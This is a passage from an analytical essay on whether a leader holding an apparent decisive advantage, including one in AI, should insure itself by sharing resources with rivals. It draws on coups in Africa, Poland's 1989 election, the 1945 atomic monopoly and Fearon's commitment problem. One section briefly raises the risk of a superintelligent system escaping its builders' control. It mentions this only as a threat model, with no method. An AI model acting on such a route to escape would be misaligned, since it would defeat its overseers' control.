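The number of claimants matters even if each asks for little. In the worked example, promising a tenth each to five rivals instead of one raises the premium to 0.30 and the break-even doubt to 9%. With nine rivals, these rise to 1 and 25%. Tomasik adds that a bargain among many factions can be unstable, because some of them may do better by leaving together and making a separate deal. He also suggests that small claimants could bargain as a group, much as employees join a group insurance plan. That would require less negotiation, though it would not reduce what they ask for.

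The leader can lose much more by granting vetoes than by granting shares. Suppose ten parties each have a veto, and each has an independent 5% chance of using it against any given project. A project that would benefit the leader then goes ahead only about 60% of the time. The loss is greatest if a veto can stop the growth that was supposed to make everyone generous. For the leader, a 5% chance of losing a gain of 3.0 is an average loss of 0.15, more than three times the loss from giving away a tenth of its resources. A party may also threaten to block a project it doesn't mind, to get paid for letting it through.

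In a contest over status, growth may not help, because only one party can come first. Drexler thinks differences in wealth could survive general abundance. In his talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poor have only orbital spacecraft. That would satisfy a leader that wants to remain the richest, but some leaders also care about the size of the gap. Suppose a leader would hold 99% of resources and its rival 1% under exclusion, compared with 90% and 10% under an inclusive settlement. If the leader's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its own holdings, inclusion lowers it by 0.04. If its utility is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its holdings to its rival's, inclusion lowers it by 1.04, about 25 times as much. Drexler admits that the desire for power over others remains a problem, and a leader that wants to be obeyed would have to give that up to grant its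 subjects a right to refuse.

If the rival spends its share on something the leader finds abhorrent, such as slavery or torture, the leader loses more than the resources it handed over, because it also counts the harm they do. Even a small share can then do great damage. If a unit of resources spent on cruelty did ten times as much harm as another unit could do good, a tenth of all resources would be enough to outweigh the rest. Forethought notes that on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones, and that some bad things may take fewer resources to produce.

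Restrictions on how shares are used can reduce this loss. Tomasik gives the example of a company that trains robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer. After a dispute, the company may use the algorithm only where it persuades an ethics committee that the need is clear, which prevents much of the suffering while giving up little of the benefit. He also suggests that people who object to such practices could pay others to adopt slightly costlier alternatives, as a town might pay a factory to pollute less. A strong leader could write similar restrictions into a settlement, but they would also apply to its own share if it turned out to be the weaker party.

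Threats are harder to deal with, because the person making one may have no interest in carrying it out. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he thinks worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably regard the world as worse than it would have been without Alice. If he is too scrupulous to make threats himself, he may lose most of his resources without Alice ever harming an animal.

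An excluded party that controls nothing cannot make such a threat, which gives a truly dominant leader a serious reason to exclude. Nobody knows how much a leader would lose by including parties that can make threats. Forethought says that it has not studied threats in depth and that little has been published about them, partly because people fear that spreading the ideas would encourage threats. It is also unsure that the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Still, it recommends trying hard to prevent them, with considerable sacrifices if necessary. For a leader designing a settlement, a ban on extortion may be worth more than several percentage points of its share.

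### Rivals inside the government

Most evidence on what happens when a leader brings rivals close to its armed forces comes from states much weaker than the leader imagined here. The political scientist Philip Roessler asked why rulers in sub-Saharan Africa so often shut other ethnic groups out of government when this invites rebellion. He argues that sharing power lowers the risk of civil war but makes it easier for rivals to seize the state in a coup. Roessler (2016) calls this the coup-civil war trap.

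An included rival brings a network of supporters who can supply information and keep order where the state hardly reaches. But he also gets access to soldiers and ministries, and neither he nor the ruler can be sure that the other won't strike first. A ruler who expels him makes a coup less likely but loses the network that might have prevented a rebellion.

Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, tested this with the Ethnic Power Relations data set, which covers ethnic groups' access to state power, and with data he gathered on the ethnicity of people behind coups and rebellions. He found that ethnic exclusion replaced the risk of a coup with the risk of civil war. Rulers were also significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them into power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after such a purge, the former allies and members of their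 ethnic groups were 16 times as likely to rebel as when they were at the top of the regime. This ratio doesn't measure how common rebellions were. Rulers presumably purged the allies they had most reason to fear, so the purge itself may account for only part of the increase.

For his later book, Roessler formed hypotheses from interviews with political actors from Darfur, in western Sudan. Bleck (2020), in *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, reports that he then tested them across 35 African countries. The data run from 1946 to 2005, according to *Very Best Friends* (2018), a blog review that also retells the main cases. In the early 1990s, Sudan's government put down a rebellion in Darfur with the help of Islamist networks among the Fur and Zaghawa peoples. President Omar al-Bashir then fell out with Hassan al-Turabi, the leader of the Islamist movement, and pushed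 him into opposition. When Darfur rebelled again, Bashir could no longer call on those networks and resorted to Arab militias and indiscriminate violence. In Congo, Laurent Kabila had taken power with Rwandan help and feared that his patrons would replace him. In July 1998 he ordered all Rwandan soldiers to leave, and a Rwandan-backed rebellion began within a week.

Other research suggests that inclusion often carries less risk. *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict* (Bormann and Steinwand 2020) examines ethnic coalitions in 137 states between 1946 and 2013. When governments brought in groups that were internally divided, and therefore more dangerous, the risk of armed conflict fell and the risk of coups hardly changed. The benefit appeared larger once the analysis accounted for governments choosing whom to include partly because they expect trouble. The sample extends far beyond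 Africa and the result concerns divided groups, so it doesn't refute Roessler, but it is evidence against a general law that inclusion sharply raises coup risk.

Many African rulers also seem to have judged inclusion worthwhile. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2012), in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, collected data on the ethnicity of cabinet ministers, mostly in autocracies. Quartz's *African governments are surprisingly ethnically inclusive but that's never stopped coups* gives their figures for 15 countries from 1960 to 2004. On average, 23% of the population belonged to groups with no minister, ranging from 8% in Guinea to about 50% in Liberia. However, a cabinet seat may be worth little more than a salary, and it is a much smaller concession than command of a brigade.

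In a note on Roessler's book, Hendrix explains that inclusion also risks a coup by the ruler's existing allies, who may turn against him because their benefits are reduced. If so, even giving money to a rival can be risky when it comes out of the allies' share.

Roessler's rulers are only loosely comparable to a dominant leader, because they need their rivals' help to govern the provinces and a state or company with a decisive advantage would not. Such a leader would therefore gain less from admitting rivals to power, and could still lose its lead to an officer or engineer with the right access. That access raises the chance that the leader ends up weaker than its rivals, and the earlier calculation allows only a small increase in that chance if the rivals are unreliable.

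### Cheap and dear terms

A leader usually gives up little by sharing resources and protecting others from harm, because it can work out in advance roughly the most it will lose. If it gives a rival a tenth of the total, it loses a tenth however the rival uses it, apart from the abhorrent uses and threats that a settlement has to rule out. It loses nothing by promising not to attack or dispossess others unless it wanted to do those things. Giving others vetoes or arms is a larger sacrifice because the possible loss has no such limit. In the worked example, a veto with a 5% chance of blocking a gain of 3.0 would raise the premium from 0.046 to 0.196 and the break-even doubt from 1.5% to about 6%. If the leader gave a rival arms or a place in the chain of command, it could lose its whole advantage.

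The boundary is not sharp. A rival can spend its income on weapons, so giving it a large share of resources may require limits on military use and inspectors to check compliance. And a rival whose veto covers only activity on its own territory, or changes to the settlement itself, has little opportunity to hold up the leader's projects.

In a review of research on authoritarian regimes, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) distinguish sharing spoils from sharing power, and argue that a ruler has not truly shared power unless going back on the deal would hurt him. This is a problem for a leader that wants to concede little. If it hands out income but keeps every means of stopping the payments, it can break its promise without penalty. Its rivals may then place little value on the promise and feel no obligation to protect the leader in return. To be believed, the leader may also have to give up some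 control, for example by letting an outside body enforce the payments. That concedes more than a bare promise does, though probably much less than a general veto or a share of the army would.

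## What exclusion costs if the advantage is illusory

A leader that excludes its rivals and then proves weaker than they are loses the share it could have secured while they still thought it strong. The rivals may also fight harder than they would have if the leader had offered them something. Once they win, they may copy its methods and exclude it in turn.

The worked example combines these losses in a single fall from 1,000 units to 1, which is a drop of 3 on the logarithmic scale. To separate them, suppose a victor who had signed nothing and bore no grudge would leave the leader 100 units, while a victor who copied the leader's methods would leave it 10. Suppose also that the struggle would destroy 9 of those 10. Each loss then accounts for 1 of the 3. Signing nothing is enough for the leader to lose its share, provided the others would have kept their word. Whether it also provokes resistance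 and imitation depends on how people react to exclusion, on which the evidence is mixed.

Resistance can also begin before anyone knows who is stronger, and may itself cause the leader's defeat. Even if the rivals' promises are worthless, so that r is zero and a settlement offers no protection, inclusion can still be the better choice if it makes the rivals fight less hard. In the worked example, victory is worth 4 more than a ruinous defeat, and the premium is 0.046. At a doubt of 5%, inclusion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of defeat by about 1.1 percentage points. The same arithmetic supported the critic who feared that inclusion would arm the rival, except that here inclusion reduces the danger.

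### Poland's communists in 1989

Poland's communist party lost power after an election held under rules it had proposed. Two waves of strikes in 1988 pushed it into the Round Table talks, held from February to April 1989, with Solidarity, the trade union it had suppressed in 1981. *The Tailor of Marrakech* (Taagepera and Kaminski, 2025) describes the resulting agreement. In the Sejm, the 460-seat lower house, the communists reserved 38% of the seats for themselves and 27% for their allies. Independent candidates, in practice Solidarity's, could compete for the other 35%. Anyone could compete for the 100 seats in a new Senate.

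The party had thus partly included its rival. But in the open contests it chose a majority rule, under which the stronger side in a province could win every Senate seat there, leaving the weaker side with none. The party expected to be the stronger side in much of the country.

The political scientist Jacqueline Hayden interviewed many of those involved for her book *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland* (2006). Andrzej Werblan, a former member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, told her that the leaders counted on 50–60% of the vote and that party headquarters expected 64 of the 100 Senate seats. Others remembered lower expectations, and a few negotiators said they had always known the party might lose. But Józef Czyrek, a senior Politburo member, warned at several meetings that the party should be careful not to do so well that it marginalised Solidarity.

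This confidence rested partly on bad polls. About 30% of people refused to answer them, many because they supported Solidarity and wanted nothing to do with communist institutions. Some who did answer doubted that their replies were secret. Even so, in January 1989 only about 26% of respondents said that the party served society well. The prime minister, Mieczysław Rakowski, recalled that by May polls gave the government side 14% and Solidarity 40%, and that the leaders assumed everyone else would vote for the government side. Rakowski said he still did not know why they had assumed this. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the party leader, explained, "We were used to winning the election no matter what!"

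The party also misread its own past elections. It took high rural turnout as a sign of loyalty, although local officials had long inflated it by letting one person vote for a whole family. Provincial party secretaries promised victory, and few in the party expected the Catholic Church to back Solidarity openly.

Several experts warned the leadership. Stanisław Gebethner, a professor who worked on the electoral law at the Round Table, proposed 13 large constituencies with seats allocated in proportion to votes. Czyrek told him the idea was academically interesting but that the provincial secretaries expected to win under majority rule. On 17 March Werblan sent Rakowski a similar proposal, estimating that it would give the party about 30 Senate seats. A small group of decision-makers considered Werblan's forecast of defeat and dismissed it as too pessimistic.

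A rough calculation shows that the party would have risked little by listening. Suppose it expected 55% of the vote and 64 Senate seats under majority rule. Under a proportional rule, it would have lost about 9 seats if it was right about its support, and gained about 30 if it was as weak as Werblan feared. If all seats were equally valuable, the break-even doubt was 9 / 39, or 23%. The political scientist David Olson, whom Hayden cites, thought the party expected only about a third of the Senate. With 30% of the vote, it would have given up about 3 of those seats under a proportional rule, and the break-even doubt would have been 9%. Both figures are much higher than the 1.5% in the worked example because the party had more to lose relative to what it could gain. But it had reason for that much doubt, since its own specialists were predicting disaster.

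Over two rounds of voting in June, Solidarity won every Sejm seat open to it and 99 of the 100 Senate seats, with about 70% of the vote. The party won about 25% and no Senate seats. It had split its own Senate vote by fielding 186 candidates against Solidarity's 100. It had also put its leading figures on a national list of 35 names, thinking this was the safest route into the Sejm. Poles voted by crossing out the candidates they did not want, and they crossed out the leadership. Voters in the Soviet Union had done the same to official candidates shortly before.

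The reserved seats did not keep the government in power. General Czesław Kiszczak, the communist nominee for prime minister, could not form a working cabinet, and in August the communists' two main allies left the coalition and sided with Solidarity. Poland had a non-communist prime minister within three months of the election, and the communist party later dissolved.

### Would another voting rule have saved the party?

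Kaminski (1999), in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, argues that the communist party agreed to the election because it overestimated its support, and that a different voting rule would have suited both sides and left the communists far better off. He proposes the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates in districts with several seats, and a vote passes to the voter's next choice if the first has already won or has no chance. This gives roughly proportional results without party lists. Avoiding lists mattered because the communists did not want to register Solidarity as a party, and hoped to win votes with popular television personalities who could stand as individuals.

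In 2025, Kaminski estimated that the old ruling parties would have held about 72–75% of the Sejm under this rule. They already had 65% of the seats, and a quarter of the open 35% would have added about 9%. That would have given them more than the two thirds needed to override the Senate, so even a heavy defeat there would not necessarily have stopped them from governing. The rule was also a realistic option, since Estonia's communists, who had the same aversion to party lists, accepted it as a compromise for their 1990 election.

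But the counterfactual depends on the allied parties staying loyal. Even with several per cent more of the seats, the communists would have lacked a majority of their own. Members of the allied parties began to waver only when they saw the scale of the defeat, so a milder result might have kept them loyal, or it might only have delayed their departure while the economy got worse. It is much safer to claim that a proportional rule would have given the party more seats than that it would have saved communism.

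Solidarity was also less harsh on the party than the voting rule had been. Taagepera and Kaminski note that the new prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, gave the communists several ministries, including the interior ministry for Kiszczak. Jaruzelski became president by one vote. Four years later, the former communists won an election. According to RRCHNM's *Solidarity Comes to Power*, part of an online history of 1989, opposition leaders showed this restraint partly because they feared that shutting the party out completely would incite its hardliners, perhaps with help from neighbouring communist states. The party still had armed men and foreign allies after losing the election. A leader that lost to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would have no forces or allies strong enough to matter.

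### Strategic fools elsewhere

Political scientists call politicians "strategic fools" when they support a reform that then hurts them. In "Strategic Fools" (2005), Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman argued that politicians choosing electoral rules often face such extreme uncertainty that they can hardly predict whether a reform will help them. In *The Capital Mistake* (2015), Figueroa objects that uncertainty is a matter of degree and that some politicians are better informed than others. He found that during Argentina's electoral reform of 1912, members of congress from districts far from the capital were more likely to misjudge their interests, unless they had missed debates to go home and gather information. In Argentina, as in Poland, the facts about support were in the provinces, far from the decision-makers in the capital.

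Poland's new parties were little better than the communists at judging their own interests. According to Taagepera and Kaminski, in the reforms of 1989, 1991 and 1993, parties voted against what turned out to be their own interest about half the time, which is no better than chance. The parties of the post-Solidarity right overestimated their prospects in the 1993 election. Under a new electoral law, they won about 32% of the vote but 8% of the seats.

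Some ruling parties have insured themselves in time, accepting fewer seats in good years to avoid being wiped out in a bad one. According to Figueroa, the political scientist Stein Rokkan argued that established parties in continental Europe adopted proportional representation to protect their own positions by including dangerous groups they had previously kept out. Carles Boix later described the same reform as a defence against an imminent socialist threat.

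The Argentine case, however, fits the insurance argument poorly. Before 1912, a list that won 51% of the vote in Buenos Aires province took all of the province's seats. The reform reserved a third of the seats in each district for the runner-up, which is close to an inclusive settlement. The party that had ruled since 1880 then collapsed. The reform may have helped its opponents, or the party may already have been failing, but guaranteeing the losers a share of seats did not prevent the collapse.

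### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a real atomic advantage in 1945, but officials disagreed about how long it would last. On 11 September, five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, sent President Truman a memorandum recommending a direct approach to Moscow. Under his proposal, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would stop developing the bomb as a weapon, the Americans would lock away the bombs they had, and none of the three would use one unless all three governments agreed. Stimson had earlier hoped to make political change inside the Soviet Union a condition of sharing atomic energy. He now thought Moscow would resent that demand so much that making it would be counterproductive.

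Henry Stimson's reasoning comes close to the insurance argument. He wrote that the Soviet Union would learn to make the bomb in four to twenty years, and that the date mattered much less than whether it would be a willing partner by then. He expected Soviet distrust to grow if the Americans went on negotiating while "having this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip".

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the building of the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led American wartime science, had told Stimson in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, just under four years after Stimson's memorandum.

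The American nuclear monopoly was hard to use even while it lasted. It did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, so a lead can be illusory even when the weapon works.

Truman did not follow Stimson's advice, but he did not simply exclude Moscow. In June 1946 his representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed at the United Nations that an international authority take control of dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and rejected the plan.

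An earlier and friendlier approach might well have failed too. Soviet spies had been reporting on the American project for years, and in August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that American openness would have persuaded Stalin to give up a Soviet bomb. Any agreement would also have needed inspectors, and Stalin's government was unusually unwilling to let foreigners look around.

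It is therefore hard to blame the arms race on American exclusion. Losing the monopoly did not ruin the United States either, since it still had the larger arsenal and could deter an attack. The case is good evidence that people close to a technology can misjudge a lead by many years, but it offers little evidence that excluding others because of such a mistake leads to ruin.

### Excluded groups and civil war

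Statistical studies of ethnic conflict offer many more cases of resistance. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) used the same Ethnic Power Relations data as Roessler's work on coups, but looked at politically relevant groups worldwide from 1946 to 2005. They found that the more a government excluded a group from power, the more likely the group was to start an armed conflict with it, especially if the group had recently lost power. Groups with a greater capacity to mobilise, and those that had fought before, were also more likely to rebel.

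Charles Call reached a similar conclusion about countries that had already had a civil war. In *Why Peace Fails* (2012), he examined fifteen cases in which war returned and argued that political exclusion mattered more than poverty, natural resources or a weak state. Former opponents were particularly likely to take up arms again if they had expected a place in the new order and were shut out.

Neither study can establish how much of the fighting resulted from exclusion, since governments, like Roessler's rulers, may shut out the groups they already have most reason to fear. A group's recent loss of power is a helpful clue because it comes before the rebellion, but the government may have removed the group because it already feared it. Call also has only fifteen cases, and how much exclusion mattered in each is partly a matter of judgement.

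Civil war is also rare in any one year, and many rebels lose. But small annual risks add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that exclusion raises a group's chance of rebelling from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, and that one rebellion in five overthrows the government. Over thirty years, the chance of a rebellion rises from about 6% to 16%, and the chance of overthrow rises by about 2 percentage points. That is more than the 1.1 points at which inclusion became worthwhile in the worked example, even with worthless promises. But 2 points would not be enough if the premium were twice as large, as it easily could be when the leader has to share offices and soldiers as well as money.

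### Rivals that strike before the advantage is complete

A rebel usually fights a government already in power, but a rival to a leader in AI might have to fight earlier, because it could not win later. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this point to argue against proposals for an American race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

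The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that care most about their own survival. To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and it would have to undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If both assumptions are right, a rival that foresaw this would regard the project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the work was finished.

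Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might launch such an attack even if the leader has nuclear weapons. The rival could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps small nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Full-scale retaliation would be a disaster for both sides, so the rival could not be sure that the leader would resort to it. The rival might accept that risk if the alternative was permanent subjection.

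An excluded rival might hold back from striking the leader for three reasons. It might not understand what is at stake, it might not know about the project because the leader has kept it secret, or it might believe that it can win the race itself. The first is ruled out if we assume that states are well informed, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. The third requires a close race, which the leader might lose. So the more obvious the leader's advantage, the less hope its rivals have of catching up and the more reason they have to strike.

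This argument rests on assumptions rather than data on how often states in such a position attack. The historical record is somewhat reassuring. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, although they plainly did not want China to have the bomb. Before attacking, a state also has to recognise the threat in time, know what to destroy, and believe that the damage would last. If AI confers only a large and gradual advantage, the argument is much weaker, as Katzke and Futerman accept. But a leader that justifies exclusion by saying that its lead will soon be decisive has already accepted the argument's main assumption, and has little basis for objecting when its rivals accept it too.

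Katzke and Futerman also warn that the leader could lose control of the system. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would be just as dangerous to the state that built it. A guarantee from human rivals would not protect the leader from such a system, so inclusion would reduce this danger only if it led everyone to slow down. They think it could, because they expect each state to prefer mutual restraint to a race, and to race only if it believes the others will.

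### Exclusions that succeeded

The cases so far are a biased sample. Hayden's book exists because the Polish party lost, and historians of strategic errors rarely write about ruling parties that judged their strength correctly. Before 1989, the same party had ruled for about forty years without facing a free election. Argentina's ruling party had been in office for more than thirty years, most of them under rules that gave the losers nothing. An estimate of how often exclusion fails has to include these periods, even though few people think of them as gambles that succeeded.

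This bias affects how much the leader doubts its advantage more than it affects the leader's estimate of how bad defeat would be, because a successful exclusion doesn't show how the leader would have fared if it had failed. But that estimate may be biased too, because a spectacular collapse attracts more attention than a defeated leader's early retirement on a decent pension.

Germany and Japan are the best-known examples of lenient treatment. Both tried to dominate their neighbours by force, and both surrendered unconditionally in 1945, leaving the victors to decide their treatment. Within about a decade, West Germany had received American reconstruction aid and joined NATO. Japan kept its emperor and regained its independence in 1952. Both soon became richer than they had ever been. Judged by their citizens' later living standards, defeat left them with far more than one unit in 10,000.

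The people who had made the decisions fared worse. Hitler killed himself, and the Allies hanged ten of the leading Nazis convicted at Nuremberg and seven Japanese leaders convicted in Tokyo. Whether defeat was ruinous therefore depends on whether "the leader" means a nation or the people at the top of it, though Germany as a nation also lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory, and millions of Germans lost their homes in the east. The victors also had a reason to be generous that might be missing after a contest over AI. The United States wanted Germany and Japan as prosperous allies against the Soviet Union, but a victor that dominated everyone would not need allies.

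Insurance is worth less if victors might be lenient without it. In the worked example, suppose half of all victors would leave even a defeated excluder 1,000 units, and all victors would keep a bargain. The average protection then falls from 3 to 1.5, and the break-even doubt rises from 1.5% to 3%.

The leader also has to consider how far the merciful victors and the honest ones overlap, because a victor who keeps an inconvenient promise is probably more likely than most to be generous without one. If every honest victor were also merciful, a settlement would gain the leader nothing, because the honest would have spared it anyway and the rest would break their word. In a less extreme case, a quarter of victors would be generous in any event, half would be generous only if they had promised to be, and a quarter would take everything regardless. If the leader counted everyone who would keep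 a promise, it would put reliability at three quarters and the break-even doubt at 2%. It should count only the half whose behaviour the promise would change, which raises the break-even doubt to 3%.

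## Whether the included parties keep the bargain after power shifts

How reliably the insurance pays out depends on whether a party that has become stronger has any reason to honour terms it accepted when it seemed weak. In the worked example, a leader with a 25% doubt about its own power should include its rivals if there is at least a 5% chance that they would keep the bargain. That chance has to be at least 14% if the leader's doubt is 10%, and at least 29% if it is 5%.

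### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so rational states should always be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides would like the bargain, but at least one would later gain by breaking it, and the other knows this.

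He illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. If there were a sheriff, they could agree to leave each other alone. Without one, neither can trust the other, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a man shot in the back can't retaliate.

The same thing happens between states when one of them is gaining power. In Fearon's model, two states divide a flow of benefits every year, and the winner of a war takes the whole flow permanently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the flow is 1 unit a year and both states discount the future by 10% a year, so the whole flow is worth 10 units. Each state loses 1 unit by fighting, whoever wins. State A has a 40% chance of winning a war this year, but an 80% chance from next year on.

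If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. From next year, fighting would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to B, so A could offer it a tenth of the benefits each year and B would have to accept. Even if A let B have everything this year, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to B, so B attacks now. Yet both would do better with a permanent split of 60% for B and 40% for A, which is worth 6 to B and 4 to A, against 5 and 3 from war. A would promise this split, but B knows that A would revise it a year later.

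In general, B attacks when δ × p₂ − p₁ is greater than k × (1 − δ)². p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after its rise, δ is the weight each side puts on next year relative to this one, and k is the damage a war would do to B. In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01.

In this model, neither state is greedy, and each knows the other's motives perfectly. B distrusts A only because of the position A will be in. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914, which might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. The promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fear of Russia's growing strength was one reason German leaders were willing to risk a general war.

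*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of breakdown, including coups and long civil wars. Bargaining fails if power shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the parties save by not fighting. For very patient states, if a war would destroy a fraction d of what is at stake, bargaining fails once the shift in the probability of victory exceeds d / (1 − d). This threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy 20%, and no shift is large enough to cause a war that would destroy half. A decisive strategic advantage might take a rival from an even chance of victory to near certainty, a shift of 50 points, and bargaining would then fail unless war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake.

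A leader that relies on an inclusive settlement is in B's position if its rival turns out to be stronger, except that B sees A's rise coming and the leader discovers its mistake late. Once the rival knows its own strength, it has the same temptation as A, and a leader that begins to suspect the truth has B's reason to strike first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and claims that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

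Fearon describes a partial remedy, in which a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. Under the classical balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A leader could ask for a similar arrangement, so that each side holds assets it can use to defend its share. This makes the terms more reliable, but it also requires a truly dominant leader to give up more, since arms and territory are among the most valuable things such a leader could concede.

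### Reasons to keep a promise made in weakness

Gratitude is probably the least dependable reason to keep the bargain. A new government need not feel grateful for favours done to the old one, and a rival may think a leader who shared only as insurance did it no favour.

Reputation matters to a victor that still needs to be trusted, because a state that breaks a treaty may find it harder to borrow, trade and make alliances. This constraint disappears if the victor dominates everyone, since it then no longer needs lenders or allies.

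Repeated dealings can sustain a bargain even without goodwill. Suppose a victor receives 90 units a year under the settlement and could take all 100 by breaking it. If the weaker side can respond with sabotage or a boycott that reduces the victor's income to 80 in every later year, the victor gains 10 once and then loses 10 a year. It should keep the bargain unless it values next year's income less than half as much as this year's. But if breaking the bargain also removes the weaker side's power to respond, the victor gets 100 every year and is better off breaking it.

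Some leaders can rely on outside enforcement. A company that shares its profits with competitors can sign a contract and enforce it in court, so r may be close to 1 as long as none of the companies grows more powerful than the state. Great powers have no such court. Powell compares their situation to a commercial dispute in which arbitration would be cheaper for both sides than a lawsuit, but the loser is free to ignore the arbitrator.

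All these reasons except gratitude weaken as the victor's superiority grows. A leader that wrongly believes it is ahead may be about equal to its rival or far behind. If the two are about equal, the leader can still retaliate, so the bargain is likely to hold, but the leader also needs it less. If the rival is far ahead, the leader needs the bargain badly and has little means of enforcing it. A leader that multiplies average reliability by average protection will therefore think itself better insured than it is. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, with protection of 1 and reliability of 0.8 against an equal, and protection of 3 and reliability of 0.1 against a dominant rival. Multiplying the averages gives 0.9 and a break-even doubt of about 5%. The correct average of r × g is 0.55, which gives nearly 8%.

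### Victors who bind themselves

Institutions might hold a strong state to its promises where nothing else does. According to *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2001), a state that wins a great war can dominate the others with its new power, abandon them and go home, or try to turn its temporary lead into an order they accept. To get their acceptance, it has to calm their fears of domination and abandonment, so it joins institutions that restrict how it uses its power. In return, the weaker states commit to rules that suit the victor.

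Ikenberry thinks that victors do this partly because they expect to decline. Henry Nau quotes him in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), an exchange of letters about the book, describing the leading state as "sitting on a declining power base" and saying that institutions extend its benefits into the future. This is close to the insurance argument, except that Ikenberry's victor has a real lead and expects it to shrink, while an overconfident leader may never have had one.

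Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. In 1815, Britain wanted a general guarantee of security, but most of the states involved were not democracies and could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander of Russia, for example, ran a highly personal and eccentric foreign policy. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was possible in 1919, but that Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and the poor use of American power were enough to prevent it. After 1945, the United States was far stronger than Britain had been in 1815 or than it had itself been in 1919, and it was dealing mainly with democracies. Between 1944 and 1951, it led the creation of the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the United Nations, NATO and several alliances in Asia.

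Ikenberry argues that a large gap in power helps because the strong state can give up short-term gains and the weak ones have more to fear without an agreement. Democracy helps because foreigners can see how decisions are made and have opportunities to influence them. If such institutions work, they "limit the returns to power", so the losers know that their losses are limited and temporary. As evidence, Ikenberry points out that the Western order outlasted the Soviet threat. He also argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit their weakness.

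In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised the book but doubted that institutions can restrain a dominant state. He argued that a strong state can use an institution it controls to bind weaker members, but that no institution can bind the strong state itself, because one it does not control lacks the means. Schweller thought America's allies had not turned against it because they saw little history of imperialism and so trusted its intentions. In the later exchange he added that the United States did not look very restrained after the Cold War, when it rushed to enlarge NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans.

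Robert Jervis accepted much of this. He agreed that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules, but thought they can affect what those leaders want and are able to do long before then. Officials get used to working through institutions. Exporters who benefit from lower tariffs press for lower ones still, which is how the GATT, a loose trade agreement, prepared the way for the stronger World Trade Organization. Even Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet Union's chief ideologue, argued against sending troops into Poland in 1981 because Moscow had done too much work for peace to change its position.

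Jervis's most useful example is Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, which he attributes largely to NATO having met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. An included party is more reliable if it never builds the means to overturn the settlement than if it has them and promises not to use them.

Schweller replied that Jervis's claim is hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say that states would have broken the rules more often without the institutions. He proposed testing it by looking at how often states break the rules as the dominant power declines. If habit and learning matter, they should break the rules less and less, even during the decline. If they break them more often, the institutions mostly reflected the dominant power's strength.

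The order of 1945 has not yet been tested on what matters most for insurance, which is whether an included party keeps the bargain once it is the stronger side. West Germany and Japan became rich inside that order, but neither became strong enough to dominate the United States. The habits that Jervis describes also took decades to form, and rivals in AI might have only a few years.

### Courts as insurance for politicians

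Parties within a country make similar bargains whenever they write a constitution, and power has shifted between them often enough to provide more evidence. Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that parties which don't know how strong they will be choose rules that protect the losers, with many checks on whoever governs. If they know that one side is stronger, that side writes rules to suit itself, and the rules last only as long as its strength does. Poland's communists chose rules in 1989 as though they knew they were the stronger side.

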